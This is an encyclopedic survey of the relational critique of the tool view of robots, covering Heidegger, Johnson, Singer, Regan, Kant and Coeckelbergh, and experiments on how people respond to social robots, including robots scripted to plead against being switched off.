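# The relational critique of the view that robots are mere instruments

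## The view of technology as a tool, and the usual test for moral standing

The relational critique is a position in robot ethics. Its proponents hold that the ordinary view of machines as tools does not fit social robots, which engineers design to interact with people through cues such as gaze, speech and touch. They also hold that whether an entity counts morally depends on how people relate to it and cannot be determined from its inner features. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have led the argument since the late 2000s.

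The critique targets the instrumental theory of technology, or tool view, and the properties approach, a test for deciding who or what counts morally. Both get much of their strength from sounding like common sense.

### Technology as a means to human ends

The usual starting point is an essay of the 1950s by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology*, remarks that everyone already knows two answers to the question of what technology is. It is a means to an end, and it is a human activity. The two answers belong together, because setting ends and then finding and using the means to them is something people do. A hydroelectric plant on the Rhine is far more complicated than a sawmill in the Black Forest, but people built both of them to get something done. Heidegger calls this the instrumental definition and grants that it is correct, even for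 modern machinery. (He then argues that a correct definition can still miss what a thing essentially is, and that technology is also a way in which the world comes to appear to people, for instance as a stock of energy on call.)

In *Critical Theory of Technology*, the American philosopher Andrew Feenberg describes this as the most widely accepted view of technology. On this view, tools serve their users and are neutral in several ways. People can use a tool for whatever ends they choose. It works equally well under different political systems, so a steam turbine works as well under socialism as under capitalism. The causal knowledge behind it holds everywhere, and so does the standard of efficiency by which people judge it. Neutrality about ends matters most for robots. If a hammer has no purposes of its own, then praise and blame for what happens with it go to whoever swings it.

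Deborah Johnson, a founder of computer ethics, applied this idea to computers. In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) argues that however independently future computers behave, they will remain the direct or indirect products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions. She uses a standard account of action with five conditions: the agent has internal mental states, including an intention to act; there is an outward bodily event; the internal states cause that event; the event has an effect; and the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. Johnson accepts that a computer plausibly meets all but the first. Even if we stretched the term "mental" to cover a computer's states, she says, the computer would still lack an intention to act, which comes from an agent's freedom.

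Johnson's example is a landmine that kills a child who steps on it years after a war. Nobody intended that child's death, and nobody was operating the mine, but the explanation of the death still includes the designer who made the mine to explode under pressure and the soldiers who laid it. Johnson says the same of a program that breaks into other people's computers and learns better methods as it goes. If its makers cannot foresee what it will do, they are responsible for the risk they took.

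Gunkel (2017), in *Mind the gap*, bases his account of the instrumental theory on Heidegger, Feenberg and Johnson, none of whom fully accepts the theory. Heidegger thinks the instrumental definition of technology is shallow. Feenberg describes the doctrine that technology is neutral but rejects it, because he thinks modern technology embodies the values of a particular civilisation and its elites. Johnson calls landmines and computers "far from neutral", because designers build their intentions into them. The theory is more a background assumption of engineers, lawyers and most people who use technology than a position held by any one philosopher.

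### Responsibility for machines, and obligations to them

The assumption combines two claims that need separate arguments: that people are responsible for what machines do, and that people owe machines nothing.

The claim about responsibility has more defenders. Gunkel presents the case for it fairly, although he thinks it fails for machines that replace workers rather than merely serve as their tools. On this view, blaming a robot is a mistake because it treats an object as an agent. It also lets people evade responsibility, as in the proverb about the poor carpenter who blames his tools. When a bank clerk says an error was the computer's fault, everyone can stop looking for the person who should answer for it.

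The claim about what people owe rests on a different idea, that a tool has no good of its own. A corkscrew has no plans to thwart and no welfare to reduce, so someone who breaks it may well wrong its owner but does not wrong the corkscrew itself.

Someone can accept the first claim without accepting the second. A newborn baby is responsible for nothing, yet adults owe her a great deal. Johnson's paper addresses only responsibility. Her account requires that an action affect someone who can be harmed or helped, and she does not ask whether a computer could be harmed or helped. The two questions are easy to confuse, though. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers describe the idea that computers might become moral agents as covering both a reluctance to turn them off and a readiness to hold them responsible for good and evil deeds. Only the readiness concerns agency, because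 a reluctance to turn a computer off suggests that doing so might wrong it.

The debate over the relational critique is mainly about whether anyone could have a duty to a robot, though questions of blame also come up often.

### Agents, patients and the properties approach

Philosophers distinguish moral agents, whom others can hold responsible for what they do, from moral patients, whom an agent can wrong. Most adults are both. The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan uses "patient" more narrowly, for those who lack the capacities that agency requires, such as the ability to apply impartial moral principles to their own decisions. The wider usage, which allows a being to be both, has become more convenient because it separates what a being can do from what others may do to it.

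Moral standing means counting morally for one's own sake, and rights are its strongest form. A vandal who slashes a painting does something wrong, perhaps seriously wrong, but wrongs the owner and the public rather than the painting, because the painting doesn't count morally for its own sake.

How, then, does anyone decide what has standing? The usual method is to look for a property that confers it. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, sets out the reasoning as a syllogism:

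- Entity *x* has property *p*.
- Any entity that has property *p* has moral standing *s*.
- So entity *x* has moral standing *s*.

The logic is beyond reproach. If both premises are true, so is the conclusion. The opening premise is a factual claim about the entity, of the sort that a biologist or a psychologist might help to settle, and the other is a moral claim about which properties matter. (Coeckelbergh himself doubts that anyone can be certain of either.)

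Most of the traditional argument has been over what *p* should be. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975), follows the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham in choosing sentience, meaning the capacity to suffer. Regan sets a stricter test, on which a being has standing if it is the "subject of a life". Such beings, he explains in *The Case for Animal Rights* (2004), see and hear, believe and desire, remember and anticipate, plan and intend, and what happens to them matters to them. He declines to say exactly where in the animal kingdom this begins. He draws his line at mentally normal mammals of a year or more, because he thinks they clear any reasonable threshold, and adds that birds very probably qualify and that fish may.

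A two-year-old sheep is the subject of a life, and whatever is the subject of a life has what Regan calls inherent value, so the sheep has inherent value. Regan holds that this value does not come in degrees and does not depend on how happy, talented or useful its bearer is, so the sheep has as much of it as the shepherd. In his view, nobody may treat the sheep as a resource, and no sum of benefits to others can justify deliberately harming it. Singer cannot accept that last claim because, as a utilitarian, he weighs interests against each other. The two philosophers disagree about much of ethics but use the same form of argument to decide who has moral standing.

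The syllogism makes having the property *p* sufficient for moral standing, but not necessary, so it cannot by itself exclude robots. Regan, for example, is explicit that being the subject of a life is a sufficient condition for inherent value. To conclude that a machine has no standing because it lacks *p*, a philosopher needs the stronger premise that nothing without *p* has standing, and must defend that premise separately. Singer does hold something like this about sentience, since he thinks that a being that can neither suffer nor enjoy anything has no interests to consider.

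The approach asks people to set aside how attractive or familiar a creature is and consider what it is actually like. It has a good record. Coeckelbergh, a critic of the approach, acknowledges that Western societies reasoned this way when they extended moral standing to slaves, to women and, in part, to some animals.

### Indirect duties

People can have duties concerning a being that has no moral standing. The classic source for this idea is Immanuel Kant's treatment of animals in the *Lectures on Ethics*. Kant describes a dog that has served its master long and faithfully and is now too old to work. He argues that the master ought to keep the dog until it dies. If the master shoots it, he does not fail in any duty to the dog, but he damages his own humanity, because a man who is cruel to animals becomes hard in his dealings with people. Kant points to engravings by William Hogarth in which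 a child torments a dog or a cat, then as a grown man drives his cart over a child, and ends as a murderer.

This duty is indirect because it concerns one being but is owed to another. In the lectures, Kant even extends the idea to inanimate objects. He says people ought not to destroy things that still have some use, because somebody else might want them.

The lectures survive only as students' notes, as the Harvard philosopher Christine Korsgaard points out, but Kant argued much the same in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, which he published himself. Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures* (2004) explains the reasoning he gives there. Having a duty to someone means being constrained by their will. Only a being that can make moral laws for itself and others can impose this constraint, and animals cannot make such laws. Human beings therefore owe it to themselves not to treat animals cruelly, since cruelty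 dulls a sympathy that serves them well in their relations with other people. Kant still asks quite a lot of people, who may kill animals only quickly and without pain, may not work them beyond their strength, and should be grateful to an old horse as if it were a member of the household.

The problem is the reason Kant gives. According to *A direct Kantian duty to animals*, his view forbids many of the right things, but it treats the person who commits the cruelty, rather than the animal, as the one wronged. Korsgaard, a Kantian herself, thinks that Kant misread the implications of his own theory and that his arguments show why people have obligations to animals. Indirect duties also have a practical weakness when they rest on the claim that cruelty spreads from animals to people. If a certain kind of cruelty has no such effect, this particular reason against it no longer applies.

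When the idea is applied to machines, someone can accept that people owe nothing *to* a robot and still think it wrong to torture one for fun.

### From "is" to "ought"

Both sides in the debate also rely on a principle from David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complains that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without noticing the change. He says that an "ought" expresses a new relation, and that a writer who introduces one should explain how it follows from entirely different claims. The principle that "is" does not entail "ought" is now called Hume's Law, although scholars still dispute how to read the passage, as Millgram (1997) notes in *Hume on Practical Reasoning*. A modest version is enough here, namely that an argument cannot reach a moral conclusion without a moral premise.

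The properties syllogism passes this test because its second premise is explicitly moral. The tool view, as people usually state it, does less well. It moves from the fact that engineers built a robot to serve people to the moral conclusion that people owe it nothing. That step needs a premise such as "nothing that people produce for their own ends has a claim on them", which is not obviously true. Farmers breed sheep for wool and meat, and if Regan is right, they still owe those sheep respect.

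Hume's point applies equally in the other direction, because the fact that many people are gentle with robots does not imply that they ought to be.

### A robot pet and a toaster

Suppose a careless visitor to a care home knocks a toaster and a robot off a table, and both break. The robot, Paro, is shaped like a baby seal and serves as a companion to some elderly people. Has the visitor wronged the toaster or the robot?

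A defender of the tool view says no in both cases, for the same reason. People made the toaster to brown bread and the seal to comfort residents, so both are instruments, even if one is subtler than the other. The visitor should apologise to their owners. If the seal had overheated and burned someone, the manufacturer or the home would have been responsible.

A defender of the properties approach also says no, but only after asking whether the thing can suffer, or whether anything that happens to it matters to it. The answer is obvious for the toaster. It is less obvious for the seal, but the seal has sensors and motors and, as far as anyone can tell, no feelings. The defender also holds that only beings with the relevant property have standing, and so concludes that the seal has none. This reasoning does not depend on who made the seal or for what purpose.

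The two views would lead to different conclusions if engineers ever built a robot seal that could feel pain. Anyone who follows Singer would have to accept that people could wrong it, whatever its makers intended. A strict defender of the tool view would still have no reason to think so, since the seal would be as much a product of human decisions as one that felt nothing.

Both the tool view and the usual test for moral standing would leave out the resident who has stroked the robot seal and talked to it every afternoon for three years. She is a satisfied user of the device on the first view, and on the second she may be mistaken about what is inside it. Yet, as Coeckelbergh observes, people who live with robot pets usually know very well that they are dealing with a machine.

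## How people treat social robots, and what this can show

Many people respond socially to things they know are machines, for example by stroking a robot seal. Since the early 1990s, researchers have watched people flatter computers, hug robots and hesitate to switch them off, and critics of the view that robots are mere tools rely heavily on these observations. The findings vary a good deal in quality. Some come from samples of 15 or 20 people, and one of the most famous has failed to replicate.

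### Politeness to desktop computers

Research on how people treat social robots began with ordinary computers. In 1994, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford published an experiment on whether people are polite to computers. Heyselaar (2023) describes the procedure in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, which set out to repeat it. Each student read 20 facts about American culture on a computer, took a 12-question test, and received a score along with messages in which the program praised its own tutoring. The students then rated the computer on adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly", ten of them on the same machine and ten on an identical one in the next room. Those who used the same machine gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 for the others. People tend to judge someone more gently when that person is the one asking, and these students seemed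 to treat the computer the same way.

Nass and Byron Reeves brought this and similar results together in *The Media Equation* (1996). According to the summary in *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, users also returned favours to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, while fully aware that they were dealing with a computer. Reeves and Nass offered an evolutionary explanation, that human brains react automatically to social cues because for most of human history only living things, and mostly other people, behaved socially. They claimed that this reaction occurs in everyone, however experienced with technology. They distinguished it from anthropomorphism, the attribution of human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that may lack them, which they thought takes conscious belief and effort.

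A later experiment casts doubt on that last claim. Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and both groups rated the computer 5.7. Heyselaar thinks the effect depends on novelty, since a computer that commented on your work was strange in the early 1990s and no longer is. If so, people may stop treating social robots socially once they are used to them. But Heyselaar also suggests that people today may assume all computers share data, so moving to the next room gave them no reason to be more candid. Both scores were in fact close to the polite score of 1994, though it is risky to compare students from different continents about three decades apart. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a study of how people talk to chatbots, acknowledges that novelty may matter but still predicts that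 the effect will hold for chatbots, which are new and give richer social cues than desktop computers did.

### Switching a robot off

A robot has a face and a voice, so one would expect stronger reactions. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with an iCat, a 38-centimetre robot that can smile, frown and talk. For each participant, the robot made either clever or useless suggestions and was either courteous or pushy. According to the instructions, the participant would have to switch the robot off at the end, which would erase its memory and personality forever. The robot then begged to stay on, and as the participant turned the dial, its speech slowed down like that of the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

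All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average when it was clever and courteous, and 11.8 seconds when it was dim and pushy. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that people saw the more capable and agreeable robot as more alive, but they ask readers to treat the numbers with great care, since each group had only 8 or 11 people and individual times varied enormously. Hesitation is hard to interpret in any case, because someone may pause out of pity or to hear what the robot will say next.

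Bartneck had already found that people can harm a robot despite such reluctance. In a 2005 study, his team repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells participants to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks, with a robot as the learner. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports that every participant went to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40 per cent in the matching experiment with a human learner. The participants carried on even though they were uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot.

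### Reports from homes and battlefields

The American sociologist Sherry Turkle spent years interviewing children and elderly people who had lived with robotic toys and companions, including the seal Paro, and reported the results in *Alone Together* (2011). Children told her that their toys were "alive enough" for the purpose at hand, a category that fits neither people nor appliances. Turkle took this as a warning that people may settle for machines that act as if they care but cannot.

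The military stories are stranger because nobody designed these robots to be sociable. A PackBot is a small tracked vehicle that bomb-disposal teams send towards explosives. Soldiers have given these robots names, and Menne, who studies emotional reactions to robots, mentions media reports of funerals for them. In 2007 the journalist Joel Garreau reported in the *Washington Post* that a mine-clearing robot had lost most of its legs in a test and was still dragging itself forward when an army colonel stopped the test because he found it inhumane. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) collects more such stories, but it also includes a sailor's remark that when a robot dies, you don't have to write a letter to its mother. Julie Carpenter later interviewed 23 bomb-disposal specialists, who spoke of anger and sadness at losing a robot but were also clear that it was a tool.

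These accounts show that people become attached to robots outside the laboratory, even people with good reason to think of a machine as equipment. They can't show how common this is, because journalists don't write about soldiers who felt no attachment.

### Robovie in the closet

Behaviour alone does not show what people think they are doing. For *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) therefore interviewed children at length after a staged encounter with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Ninety children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, spent about 15 minutes with the robot. It shook hands, showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94 per cent gave. Then an experimenter interrupted the game and said that Robovie had to go into the closet. Robovie replied that this was unfair, that the remark "you're just a robot" had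 hurt its feelings, and that it was scared of the dark, but the experimenter put it in the closet anyway.

In the interview, 60 per cent of the children said that Robovie had feelings and 77 per cent that it could be their friend. Asked about the closet, 54 per cent said that it was not all right to put Robovie there. For a person, the figure was 98 per cent, and every child thought it fine to put a broom there. Kahn and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, counting a judgement as moral only if the child also condemned the practice in a country where everyone does it and gave a reason to do with fairness or welfare. By this standard, 31 per cent objected morally to putting Robovie in the closet and 74 per cent to putting a person there.

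Although many of the children sympathised with Robovie, few objected to its being owned or sold. Only 14 per cent said that a person could not own it and 11 per cent that a person could not sell it, although 42 per cent thought it should be paid for its work. But 63 per cent objected when the interviewer described a world without humans in which aliens sold Robovie. When asked about people, the children may have been deferring to the familiar rule that people can sell their belongings. The 15-year-olds were less likely to object to the closet (37 per cent) than the 9-year-olds (57 per cent) or the 12-year-olds (70 per cent).

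Every child heard Robovie's plea, so the study can't separate the effect of the plea from that of the friendly fifteen minutes before it. A hidden operator controlled Robovie, though 81 per cent of the children rejected the suggestion that someone was doing so. Kahn and colleagues used the operator deliberately, to find out how children would regard a robot more advanced than any available at the time. The children were therefore judging a robot with abilities that Robovie did not have.

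Kahn and colleagues also point out a problem with how earlier research on AIBO, a robot dog, measured moral standing. In one study 76 per cent of children granted AIBO moral standing, compared with 86 per cent who granted it to a living dog. Two of the questions behind that figure were whether it would be OK to throw AIBO in the garbage or to destroy it, but many people would also say no if asked the same about an expensive computer, or about slashing a painting. Among adults who wrote about AIBO on internet forums, some 60 per cent attributed mental states to it, but only 12 per cent of the postings attributed moral standing to it.

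### Watching someone hurt a robot

Other researchers measured bodily reactions, which are harder to fake than answers to questions. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012) showed people one video of a person treating Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot, kindly and another of a person torturing it. The torture video raised viewers' physiological arousal and left them with more negative feelings and with concern for the robot. Some viewers had played with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand and others had never seen it, but this made no difference. The result is some evidence against the view that concern for robots grows out of a shared history, though ten minutes is a short time to form a relationship.

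Smithsonian Magazine's *Neuroscience Explores Why Humans Feel Empathy for Robots* reported that the same group then scanned the brains of 14 people while showing them affectionate and harsh treatment of a human, a robot and an inanimate object. *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography* (Suzuki, Galli and colleagues, 2015) reports that the scans showed significantly more activity in the right limbic system, a region involved in emotion, when the victim of violence was human. The magazine therefore overstated the similarity when it described the brain's response to the robot as the same as its response to the human.

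Suzuki and colleagues studied the timing of the response by recording electrical activity from the scalps of 15 people as they looked at photographs of human and robot hands. In each photograph, a knife was either cutting a finger or positioned just to one side. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds after a picture appeared, only the human hands produced a clear difference between painful and harmless scenes. Between 500 and 650 milliseconds, the painful scenes produced a larger signal for both human and robot hands. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that empathy for the robot starts more weakly, perhaps because it is hard to take a robot's point of view. However, they acknowledge that the difference between the human and robot patterns at the earlier stage was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). The robot hand also had the same basic shape as a human one, so the result may not apply to robots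 with grippers or no hands. In separate ratings, the knife raised participants' estimates of pain more for human hands than for robot hands.

In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) showed 39 students human and robot faces, some with a needle in the skin or casing, and measured blood flow in the front of the brain. The students rated the humans as feeling more pain than the robots, but the researchers found no difference in brain response between the two. This doesn't show that the brain treats human and robot pain alike, because they also found no difference between faces with a needle and faces without one, even for humans. The method may have missed real differences in brain response.

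### A robot that asks to stay on

Bartneck's participants all obeyed an instruction to switch off the robot, whereas Horstmann and colleagues gave people a choice. Eighty-five participants, nearly all of them students, planned a week's activities with a small humanoid robot called Nao and answered its questions about their preferences. Nao joked with some of them and told them about itself, saying for example that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself, but only recorded the answers of the others. A voice over a loudspeaker then said that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao responded to about half of the participants by saying that it was scared and pleading not to be switched off.

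Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left Nao on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. That is a large effect for two sentences of speech, though 70 per cent of those who heard it still tried to switch the robot off. Some of those who left it on said that Nao did not want to be switched off or that they felt sorry for it, which are roughly the reasons one would give about a person. Others were curious about what would happen, were afraid of doing something wrong with the equipment, or left it on because they had been given the choice.

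People who had the friendlier conversation with Nao were no more likely to leave it on, and when it pleaded they reached for the button sooner, after about 6 seconds on average, compared with 14 for the others. Horstmann and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They guess that an emotional outburst from a robot that had stuck to its task puzzled people enough to make them stop and think. People did like the friendly robot more, and those who liked it more felt somewhat more stressed afterwards.

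### Attachment to chatbots

Laboratory encounters with robots last minutes, and much of the recent evidence about longer attachments concerns companion chatbots such as Replika, which have no body. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, cite a study in which users felt guilty about causing a chatbot's "death" by deleting the app, and about being unable to give it enough emotional support. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, cite 2025 work by De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, who found that users' mental health measurably worsened when the company changed Replika's personality.

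Heyselaar describes contrary evidence from a study in which people chatted with a bot over three weeks and rated it lower on intimacy and likeability with every conversation. People who still use Replika after months may be the ones it suited from the start. A defender of the tool view can also accept that the users' grief is real. A company that upsets its customers by altering a product has wronged them, but this doesn't settle whether it has also wronged the product.

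### What moves people to grant standing

Two groups of researchers have asked more directly what makes people think that an artificial system has moral standing. In *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021) drew on Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's view that standing arises in relations. They reasoned that interacting with a system might therefore change how much standing people think it has, and tested this with a program that generates paintings. 140 people rated the program's mental capacities either before or after putting a price on ten of its paintings. The average rating for its capacity to feel was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 4, and seeing the paintings first made no significant difference to this rating.

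In a further experiment, 263 people also answered questions about the program's moral standing, such as whether it deserved protection or was more than just a tool. Some were first shown what were supposedly other people's estimates of the paintings' prices, with the figures tripled or cut to a third. Inflated figures led people to value the paintings more highly, but not to rate the program's moral standing any higher, and those ratings averaged 1.17 out of 4. The most striking effect came from the earlier experiment, in which people who had just answered questions about the program's mind valued its paintings at about 2,150 dollars on average, against about 3,240 dollars for people who had not yet considered those questions. Thinking about a thing's properties seems to affect how people relate to it, at least in the case of a program that paints.

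This is weak evidence against the relational approach. Lima and colleagues admit that pricing pictures is a limited form of relationship, and say they were not trying to confirm or debunk anyone's philosophy. They also measured opinions about standing, whereas Gunkel and Coeckelbergh make a claim about standing itself.

Ladak and colleagues used a much larger sample of 1,163 people in the United States and a market-research method called a conjoint experiment. Each participant read 13 pairs of descriptions of artificial beings and chose which being in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions varied at random, so the researchers could work out how much each of 11 features affected the choice. Describing a being as acting on moral judgements "to a great extent", rather than "not at all", made people 23.7 percentage points more likely to choose it, and expressing emotions added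 22.1 points. Recognising emotions, cooperating with humans and having a human-like body added 16 to 18 points each, while autonomy, language and trying to avoid damage added 10 to 12 each. The researchers suspect that people find AI threatening and so reserve their concern for systems that seem well disposed towards them.

Pasandi and Pasandi count the survey as direct support for a relational ethics because, they argue, the public already reasons from behaviour and social cues rather than from verified consciousness. (They also list autonomy among the main drivers of concern, although Ladak and colleagues place it in their weakest group.) The inference is shaky. The descriptions deliberately mentioned only behaviour, because some people think that machines can't have feelings. A participant who read that a being "expresses emotions" could have inferred that it *has* emotions and chosen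 it for that reason, as the properties approach recommends. The survey results don't distinguish such a participant from one who cared about the expression alone.

Another limit is that participants had to choose one being from every pair, so someone who thought it fine to harm either still gave 13 answers about which was worse to harm. The percentages therefore show what shifts concern between artificial beings, not how much concern people have. The choices were also hypothetical, and concern in one setting may not carry over to another, as with the children who hugged Robovie and then agreed that people could sell it.

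### Response, belief and obligation

Readers of this research can easily confuse three claims: that people respond to robots socially, that people believe robots matter morally, and that robots do matter morally.

Politeness scores, hesitation times and brain recordings are evidence only of how people respond to robots. A person can flinch when a knife goes into a robot's finger without believing that anyone has been hurt, just as people cry at films without thinking that an actor has died. Reeves and Nass based their theory on reactions that occur without the matching belief, and Coeckelbergh uses the same gap between reaction and belief in his philosophical argument. The evidence for these responses is good despite the small samples, because it comes from several laboratories using quite different methods. When researchers compared robots with humans directly, people usually responded less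 strongly to the robots, and their response seldom stopped them from doing what an experimenter asked.

To learn what people believe about robots, researchers have to ask them carefully. Kahn and colleagues did this best, because they asked children for reasons and checked whether they were reporting a local custom. Their results support the limited claim that a fair number of children think a robot can be treated unfairly or hurt, while few think it has a right to liberty. The free-text answers in Horstmann's study provide a little evidence about adults' beliefs. Posts on the AIBO forums suggest that many people attribute a mind to a robot without attributing moral standing to it.

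This research cannot by itself establish that a robot matters morally. Even if every child had said that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, they could all have been mistaken. Most of the children accepted that people could own Robovie, but that doesn't settle whether it matters either. Hume's point that a moral conclusion needs a moral premise applies here. Nor do these experiments establish an indirect duty to be gentle with robots, the idea behind the legal scholar Kate Darling's proposal to protect social robots by law. The case for that duty depends on whether cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people, which the experiments did not test.

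The significance of the experiments depends on which moral premise one adds. If only sentient beings count morally, as Singer holds, the experiments are studies of a bias, useful mainly as a warning that a robot can win sympathy with a few well-chosen words. Reeves and Nass explained the response as an old evolved mechanism misfiring on a new object, which fits this reading well. If moral standing instead arises in relations, the same experiments describe what that standing depends on. A relational ethicist can add that people's tenderness towards babies also has an evolutionary explanation, and nobody calls that a misfire. The obvious reply is that babies can suffer, but this assumes the properties approach, which the relational ethicist disputes.

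## Coeckelbergh's relational account of moral standing, 2009–2014

Mark Coeckelbergh developed his case against the properties approach between 2009 and 2014, largely at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. He first dismissed talk of robot rights as fantasy, but a year later he proposed a weak version of such rights. By 2014 he thought philosophers should stop seeking a final answer about the moral standing of robots.

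### From what robots are to how they appear

Coeckelbergh had a forerunner in his own department. In *The moral status of information and information technologies*, Søraker (2007) thought that people should value information technology as an end in itself in very special circumstances. He drew on both Western and East Asian philosophy and identified two morally relevant "relational properties", constitutivity and irreplaceability. Roughly, a thing is constitutive if it is part of what makes somebody who they are, and irreplaceable if no substitute would do. A diary kept since childhood might be both. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, dates this theory to 2006. Søraker and Coeckelbergh did not cite each other in their early papers on the subject, but Harris thinks it likely that at least one influenced the other.

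Søraker's theory keeps the form of the properties syllogism and changes only *p*, from a property internal to the entity to one the entity has through its connection with somebody. Coeckelbergh wanted to move further from this syllogism.

Coeckelbergh first criticized the method of robot ethics. In *Personal Robots, Appearance, and Human Good* (2009), he complains that ethicists writing about robots spend too much time on the robot's mind. His example is David Levy, who proposed testing robots for consciousness before asking whether they should have rights. Ethics would then have to wait for proof of inner states, which is very hard to get. Coeckelbergh would rather begin with how robots appear to people, because their effect on people depends on this, whether or not they have inner states. For example, a child can find a robot's face sad even though the robot feels nothing.

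He describes this approach as openly centred on humans. He asks whether living with a robot pet is good for people, and suggests judging this by a list of human capabilities, such as play and affiliation, that he adapts from Martha Nussbaum. He says little about what people might owe the robot, though he finds one of Levy's points interesting, that hitting a robot teaches children that this is how to treat people. Not hitting the robot would then be an indirect duty of the kind Kant described. He ends by telling his colleagues to stop "indulging in fantasies about moral robots with robot rights". *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, another of his papers from that year, discusses how the appearance of artificial agents matters morally when asking whether they can be responsible for anything.

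### Objections to the properties approach

In January 2010 Coeckelbergh gave a talk called *Do zombie robots have rights?* at the University of Sussex, and published the full argument later that year. Harris believes Coeckelbergh was the first to use the label "social-relational" for this approach. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves as if it were conscious but isn't. Coeckelbergh expected that for the foreseeable future robots would at most be zombies, imitating feelings they do not have, and he asked whether people could owe anything to such robots.

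Coeckelbergh argues that the established theories set the bar too high to help. Singer requires sentience and Regan requires being a subject of a life, and no robot at the time came close to either. This objection has force only for people who already feel that some of these robots deserve some moral consideration, because a "no" is still an answer. Coeckelbergh says in the summary of his talk that he wants to justify such an intuition.

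Philosophers could adopt less demanding criteria for moral standing. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had proposed interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as criteria for artificial agents, and some machines might meet those. Coeckelbergh doubts that such criteria adequately reflect the social role robots play in people's lives. He also points out that newborn babies are neither very interactive nor very autonomous, yet everyone gives them high moral standing.

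Babies raise a wider difficulty, which animal ethicists call the argument from marginal cases. If standing depends on reason, then small children and some very old people seem to lack standing, and perhaps so does anyone who is asleep. The argument is much stronger against demanding criteria like reason than against modest ones. Singer's criterion, the capacity to suffer, includes babies. And if a property is sufficient but not necessary for standing, someone who lacks it may still have standing on other grounds. Coeckelbergh concedes that philosophers have partly dealt with this problem.

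Coeckelbergh has deeper doubts about whether we can know what gives an entity moral standing. Levy favours consciousness, Singer sentience, and Regan a set of capacities that make a creature the "subject of a life", but Coeckelbergh sees no agreed way to choose between these criteria. Even if everyone agreed on one, someone would still have to prove that a particular robot or pig met it, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could prove that a creature is the subject of a life.

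Coeckelbergh also objects that the properties approach considers each entity apart from the society it lives in, and so misses how changes in relationships contribute to changes in moral standing. A defender of the approach could accept that relationships have changed how people treat other entities, but deny that they changed those entities' moral standing. Living with dogs has surely made people kinder to them, but it doesn't follow that dogs mattered less before anyone kept them.

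### Why indirect duties do not satisfy him

One can argue for protecting robots without granting them moral standing. Virtue ethicists, for instance, can say that a compassionate person does not torment animals, and extend the point to robots. Coeckelbergh replies that this leaves open which beings call for compassion. Virtue ethicists in Aristotle's tradition also rely on properties, though human ones, because they explain why the virtues matter by appealing to human nature as rational and social.

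Coeckelbergh grants that animals and intelligent robots would fare better if everyone practised compassion, but he wonders how far this protection would extend. A person might become compassionate just by being kind to their own dog, or their own robot dog.

Coeckelbergh is most concerned that the reason for kindness should lie at least partly in the being that receives it, and not only in the good character of the person who gives it. He likewise thinks that we should protect things at least partly for their own sake, and not only because people own or enjoy them. Someone who spares a tree because she likes the view from her window has a good reason to keep it, but she hardly shows moral concern for the tree.

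Critics of Kant make much the same demand about his old dog, and it is a reasonable one. Coeckelbergh repeats it in his 2012 book *Growing Moral Relations*, where he writes that the rightness of how we treat a being must be "at least partly related to something about that entity". The sociologist Ted Benton quotes this sentence in his review of the book and remarks that Coeckelbergh's own approach is difficult to reconcile with it. The demand is awkward for Coeckelbergh because, if an entity's standing does not lie in the entity, it is unclear what about the entity could make our treatment of it right.

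### Standing that people give within relations

In the 2010 paper, Coeckelbergh argues that people respond to how an entity appears to them. He drops the requirement that they know for certain what a robot really is, and relies instead on how they experience its features within a particular relationship and society.

For Coeckelbergh, moral standing is extrinsic. People give it to an entity within their social relations, and the entity does not carry it around like a "moral backpack", as he puts it. A robot's apparent attentiveness or distress can still be a reason to give it standing, but it counts as something a person experiences, and nobody has to establish it from outside as a fact about the machine. This experience varies with the context and the person, so a child may see a playmate in the same robot that the engineer who built it sees as a prototype.

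Coeckelbergh draws on phenomenology, the tradition of Edmund Husserl and Heidegger, which studies things as people experience them. Phenomenologists hold that consciousness is always consciousness *of* something. As Coeckelbergh reads them, they also hold that people can know objects only as they appear, since nobody can step outside experience to compare the robot as it seems with the robot as it is in itself. He concludes that moral significance lies in the relation between the robot and the person's mind, rather than in either one. That relation has a history, because the society people live in influences how robots strike them before they begin to argue about robots.

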